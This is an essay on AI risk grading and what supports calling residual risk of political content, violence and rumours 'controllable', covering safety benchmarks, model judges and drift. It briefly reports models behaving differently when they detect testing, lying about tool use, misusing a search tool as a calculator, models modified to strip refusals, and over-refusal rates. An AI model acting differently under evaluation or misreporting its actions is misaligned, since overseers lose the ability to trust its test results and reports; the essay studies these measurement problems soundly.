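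OpenAI once graded its models' persuasion risk on four levels, under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. A model rated "medium" could write about as persuasively as a typical news article, and one rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, by a narrow margin.

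In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. A reasonable argument for this is that a persuasive model does little political damage until somebody uses it on many voters, and rules of use address that directly. However, these rules apply after release, whereas the old framework could have prevented the release of a very persuasive model.

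Persuasion is again among the risks to be assessed, this time under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks. One is "harmful manipulation", which covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, but would not cover an accidental error about a polling date.

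Two Chinese frameworks from 2025 also use grades. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 helped to produce, bases its grades on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The same model would get a higher grade in a government service with millions of users than in a small game. The other framework, from the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets a yellow line for each dangerous ability as an early warning and a red line that is intolerable to cross.

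| Scheme | Grades | What a high grade requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 version | Low, medium, high, critical | No release at high; no further development at critical |
| EU code of practice | Each developer defines its own tiers | More safeguards, or restricting or withholding the model, if the risk is unacceptable |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Five levels, from low to extremely serious | Nothing by itself, since it is guidance; binding duties come from other rules |
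| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Green, yellow and red zones | Stronger safeguards and controlled release in yellow; suspension in red |

The EU code lets the developer choose the tiers and decide which are acceptable. A lenient developer can set the unacceptable tier so high that no model is likely to reach it soon. The Shanghai framework fixes the consequences in advance, but the laboratory has no power over other companies, so a red result would bind only those that had agreed to the framework.

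When the laboratory tested a range of models in 2025, it put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none in the red. Under its rules, models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, but many of those it placed there were already on sale to the public.

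## When a provider can call the remaining risk controllable

A grade such as "low" or "yellow" at least belongs to a scale. "Controllable" usually stands alone, and it can express four different claims:

- Low rate: harmful answers stay below a set rate.
- Acceptance: somebody with the authority to decide has judged the remaining risk acceptable.
- Correction: the provider can detect a failure and then repair or withdraw the service.
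- Durability: the controls keep working when users, languages or models change.

A developer may find few harmful answers when testing an open-weight model, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot repair downloaded copies if someone later discovers a serious flaw. Harmful answers may also become more common if someone modifies the model. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models, including three "abliterated" ones, which had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Two of these three ranked among the four least safe models in every comparison.

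A hosted chatbot can have the opposite profile, with a high error rate but a provider that is very good at correcting errors. For example, it might get one in ten voting questions wrong, while staff check its answers against official sources every hour, correct errors the same day and notify the users affected. Whether that is enough depends on the date, because a correction that arrives after registration closes is useless.

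In practice, corrections can take longer. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas, compared three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. The last version attempted to persuade people to commit physical violence about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. Google could make this improvement for everyone who used the hosted model, but the improved version arrived as much as twelve weeks after the first.

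A provider can also accept a risk that is not low. Google, for instance, accepts an elevated risk from harmful pages in Search to preserve access to information. A chatbot that has a low rate of harmful or false content in English may have a much higher rate when it opens to Telugu speakers.

Whether the remaining risk seems controllable also depends on whether a provider assesses single interactions or repeated use. In *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究*, a proposal for assessing generative AI, 李, 齐 and 方 call the immediate risk of a single interaction "relatively controllable" (相对可控) in uses such as education and media. They add that repeated exposure may still weaken people's critical thinking. A provider that counts harmful answers one at a time would not measure this effect.

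### From a good test result to "controllable"

Providers seldom spell out how a test result supports the verdict. The usual reasoning needs five premises:

1. The test questions represent real use.
2. The judge, whether a person or a model, labels the answers correctly.
3. The results persist after updates.
4. The average failure rate reflects how serious the failures are.
5. The provider still controls the deployed system.

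Therefore, the residual risk is controllable.

Representative questions and a good judge can show that the rate of harmful or false answers is low. For that result to be durable, the rate must also stay low after updates. A provider that controls the deployed system can correct failures. Measuring severity helps with deciding whether to accept the risk, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is too much, because no test can. Even if all five premises are true, the provider can call the remaining risk controllable only once it has said which of these meanings it intends and, if it means that the risk is accepted, who accepted it.

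### Do the questions represent real use?

Most safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so their failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

A provider could reply that difficult prompts at least reveal whether a new model is better or worse than the last. OpenAI's own data count against this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared predictions made from two kinds of test with what happened after release. One was the set of "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's system cards, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other was a simulation with three steps:

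1. The researchers took a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools.
3. After release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

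This is the best available defence of the premise because it shows that a provider can test on something close to real use, but it has large gaps. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its search tool as a pretend calculator. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mostly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though it did better in the categories where the rate changed. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people with something to hide may well prefer.

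Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two OpenAI researchers calculate that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. At that rate, the fault would occur 30,000 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations.

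Sheahan and Carroll also repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to test whether outsiders could make such predictions without private data. On average, their estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates. The method was much less accurate for faults involving tools and long tasks. Their 19 categories include violence, extremism and fabricated facts, but not political content.

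Testing a model through its developer interface can also make the product look more or less harmful than it is. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 long conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through OpenAI's developer interface as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT showed more harmful behaviour.

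### Does the judge label the answers correctly?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the scoring methods of five safety benchmarks to models' answers to all five sets of prompts. ForbiddenQuestions' own method labelled 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method labelled 12% of the same answers unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details. Changing the scoring method generally altered the results more than changing the prompts did, although 13 models are too few to be sure of this.

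Judges also differ when they receive the same instructions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge answers written by GPT-4o mini. The judges were fairly consistent on prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects, but GPT-4o mini had refused most of these prompts, which made its responses easy to judge. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, and the other judges mostly disagreed. That disagreement is about the policy, so more testing would not settle it.

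Defenders of model judges point out that people also disagree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed among themselves. Kirgis and colleagues' two human graders agreed only moderately with each other, and each agreed more closely with the model judge. A model that matches human judgement this well is a reasonable substitute for human graders, but the *EUDAIMONIA* check used only 90 examples and the *Chain of Risk* check only 80.

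A high agreement rate can also mislead. If 90% of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time but detects no unsafe answers. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as counsellors, agreed with experts in 78% to 87% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

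A provider can correct its failure rate for the judge's errors if it has measured them on answers that people have checked:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of answers and detects 80% of the harmful ones. The true rate of harmful answers is about 2.5% if the judge's false alarm rate is 1%, but about 0.6% if its false alarm rate is 2.5%. Because this small difference changes the estimate about fourfold, a provider that reports a low failure rate should also report how it checked the judge.

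### Do the results last after an update?

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 hostile prompts, on illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, to four models and later to their successors. Human raters found harmful answers more common in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in 3.5, but somewhat less common in the newer models from Mistral and Alibaba. The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of the GPT and Claude increases, so only the direction is usable. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, and the researchers counted any harmful content as a failure, however mild, so part of the increase may come from fuller answers with minor faults.

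*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers some evidence that models from the same family resemble one another across generations. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, harmful compliance on a test about hateful content stayed below 0.12%, while over-refusal rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. A developer's record is therefore a fair guide to its next model, but the results for GPT and Claude show that it can't replace a new test.

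A model can change while keeping the same name. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their test two months later under the same model name in OpenAI's developer interface, the results had reversed. An earlier paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found that GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions between March and June 2023.

Some apparent changes between model versions are only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% to 7.0% of cases when asked again. If 5% of a model's answers change after an update, the update may therefore have had no effect. A provider should run its test twice on the old version before comparing it with the new one.

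Behaviour can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, possibly because of changes to the system prompt. A test on release day therefore goes out of date, and the provider should repeat it after every significant change to the model, the system prompt or the filters, and at regular intervals in between.

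### Does an average reflect severity?

HELM Safety is a public leaderboard that averages the results of several safety tests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined its four sets of prompts that might measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Nearly every model passes nearly every question on three of them, so these sets hardly distinguish between models. The fourth, HarmBench, has a pass rate of 67%, but it mixes different abilities. If a single tendency to refuse explained the scores, one number per model should predict which questions it passes. Three numbers predicted this better: one for direct requests, one for requests embedded in a longer text and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted material.

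An average score on HarmBench can hide dangerous failures. Of the 398 questions that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that helps with every chemical or biological request but refuses everything else would score about 86%, while a far less dangerous model that fails only by reproducing every protected text would score about 75%.

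Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and flattery, and estimated how reliable a combined score would be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to tell whether the combined score is nearly useless or very good, and Gringras concludes that nobody should use it to decide whether to release a model.

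Averages are more useful for finding extreme cases. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparisons, Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and the models stripped of refusals were nearly always among the least safe. But the rank of a model adapted for finance varied by nine places out of 13 depending on the test. An average can therefore justify rejecting a very bad model, but not claiming that one middling model is safer than another.

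The provider can fix this premise if it grades its failures by severity, as OpenAI did when it tested safe completions on biological questions. A service that produces ten insults in a million answers would then get a different result from one that produces ten usable attack plans.

### Does the provider still control the system?

The premise is false for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer can argue that any company offering a copy to the public takes over the provider's duties, but that company may lack the means to carry them out. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, points out in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that companies building on someone else's model often know little about its data and parameters. They can add filters or a database of approved knowledge, but they cannot effectively prevent faults inside the model.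 The academy also considers simple safeguards at the end of the chain hard to apply to open-source models.

Even with a hosted model, a developer's test of the bare model may not hold for a customer's product, because building the model into a larger program can change the results. Gringras compared direct questions with three such arrangements. Two changed the combined safety score by less than two points. The third, which splits a task into pieces for several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the copies no longer received the multiple-choice options. On the flattery test, this third arrangement made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

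A provider can most plausibly call the remaining risk controllable when it runs its own model in its own product. Even then, it has to notice a failure before it can fix it, and OpenAI did not discover the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account until her name was public. The provider also controls only its own service, so fixing the chatbot does not remove a false report that a user has already copied into a group chat.

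### Who checks the verdict after release?

A provider can test its verdict most directly by writing it down before release and comparing it with what happens. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results they would use to check them, and published their worst miss. But OpenAI made the predictions, supplied the grader and held the data. Sheahan and Carroll's public method lets outsiders make their own predictions, but only OpenAI can compare them with the real rates.

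Independent comparisons are harder to find. The Grok images provided one by accident, since they followed a published rating of "low". The assessment's main fault was that it left out generated pictures. An auditor with the original assessment and a random sample of later conversations could have checked for both wrong rates and missing risks. The EU's yearly audits would be a good time to do this.

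### Can one verdict cover politics, violence and rumours?

| Content | Who decides what counts as an error | Whether a correction can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | The state, for forbidden content; nobody with general authority, for contested questions | Often, but seldom after a vote |
| Violence | The law and wide agreement, for threats and practical help; opinions differ on depictions | Not once somebody is injured or killed |
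| Rumours | Evidence, which may arrive hours or days later | Only for people who receive the correction and have not yet acted |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results reflect these differences. They measured how closely five benchmarks agree when ranking models on the same kind of harm, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.84 for fraud and 0.80 for physical harm, but 0.39 for a category that combines hate, harassment and violence, and 0.37 for political campaigning. The benchmarks measure political harm differently even though all five draw on the rules of major AI companies. None of the ten categories covers false news.

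A refusal that satisfies a Chinese tester can count as bias in OpenAI's test, so a verdict on political content is meaningless without the name of the authority or policy that set the standard.

The correct label for a rumour can change within a day. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reports that the language models it tested produced false content in more than 10% of cases. If a 90% pass mark covered every factual error, these models would fail on falsehood alone, and the result would not measure how they handle violence. If it covered only "false and harmful" claims, someone would have to decide which errors are harmful.

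A provider should judge political content, violence and rumours separately, because a single verdict would let a good result on one compensate for a bad result on another. "Controllable" should also not mean the same thing for all three. Practical help with killing must be very rare, because correction comes too late. An error in a summary of a party's tax policy does less damage, so correcting it quickly may be enough. For rumours, the provider should mainly show that its model's answers change when the evidence does.

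### A yes-or-no verdict or a published rate?

With a yes-or-no verdict, the company knows what it must achieve before launch, the regulator knows when to intervene, and a school can choose a chatbot without interpreting statistics. A published rate creates no duty by itself, since a company could report that 30% of its answers about voting are wrong and change nothing. Publishing rates also puts honest providers at a disadvantage, because a provider that looks harder for failures will find more of them.

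*IndicSafeEval* (2026) found, in a test across several languages, that people and model judges agree more often on whether an answer is safe than on its rating on a finer scale. This is a good reason to label each answer simply as safe or unsafe. The whole service doesn't need a one-word verdict, though, because thousands of these labels can be combined into a rate of unsafe answers.

Yes-or-no verdicts are less comparable than they seem. Two services can both be "compliant" although their providers used different questions and judges, and the scoring method alone can move the unsafe share from 12% to 97%. A verdict also doesn't show how close the result was, and it gives a provider little reason to improve once it has passed. Published rates can still rest on different methods, but readers can see the differences if the provider follows Khan and Hadfield-Menell's advice and publishes the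 judge, its instructions, the threshold and the results under other reasonable scoring methods. Providers can also report the uncertainty, as Waibl and colleagues did when they ran their content filter tests five times and gave every rate on their leaderboard with a 95% interval.

The two approaches work best together. The regulator, or the provider if there is no regulator, sets a limit for each kind of harm in advance, and the service passes only if the upper end of the interval is below that limit. Suppose the limit for wrong answers about voting is 6%. A provider that finds 60 errors in 1,500 answers has an error rate of 4% and an interval of roughly 3% to 5%, so it passes. If it finds four errors in 100 answers, the rate is also 4%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 10%, so it has to test more answers or improve the service. This rule keeps the clear duty and makes the provider,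 not the public, bear the risk of a small test.

Such a provider could justifiably write: "On 1 November, people checked our answers to Spanish-language voting questions and found 4% (3% to 5%) wrong. We retest after every update and will withdraw the feature if the rate exceeds 6%." Unlike the word "controllable" alone, this statement lets a reader dispute the limit, repeat the test and check later whether the provider kept its promise.
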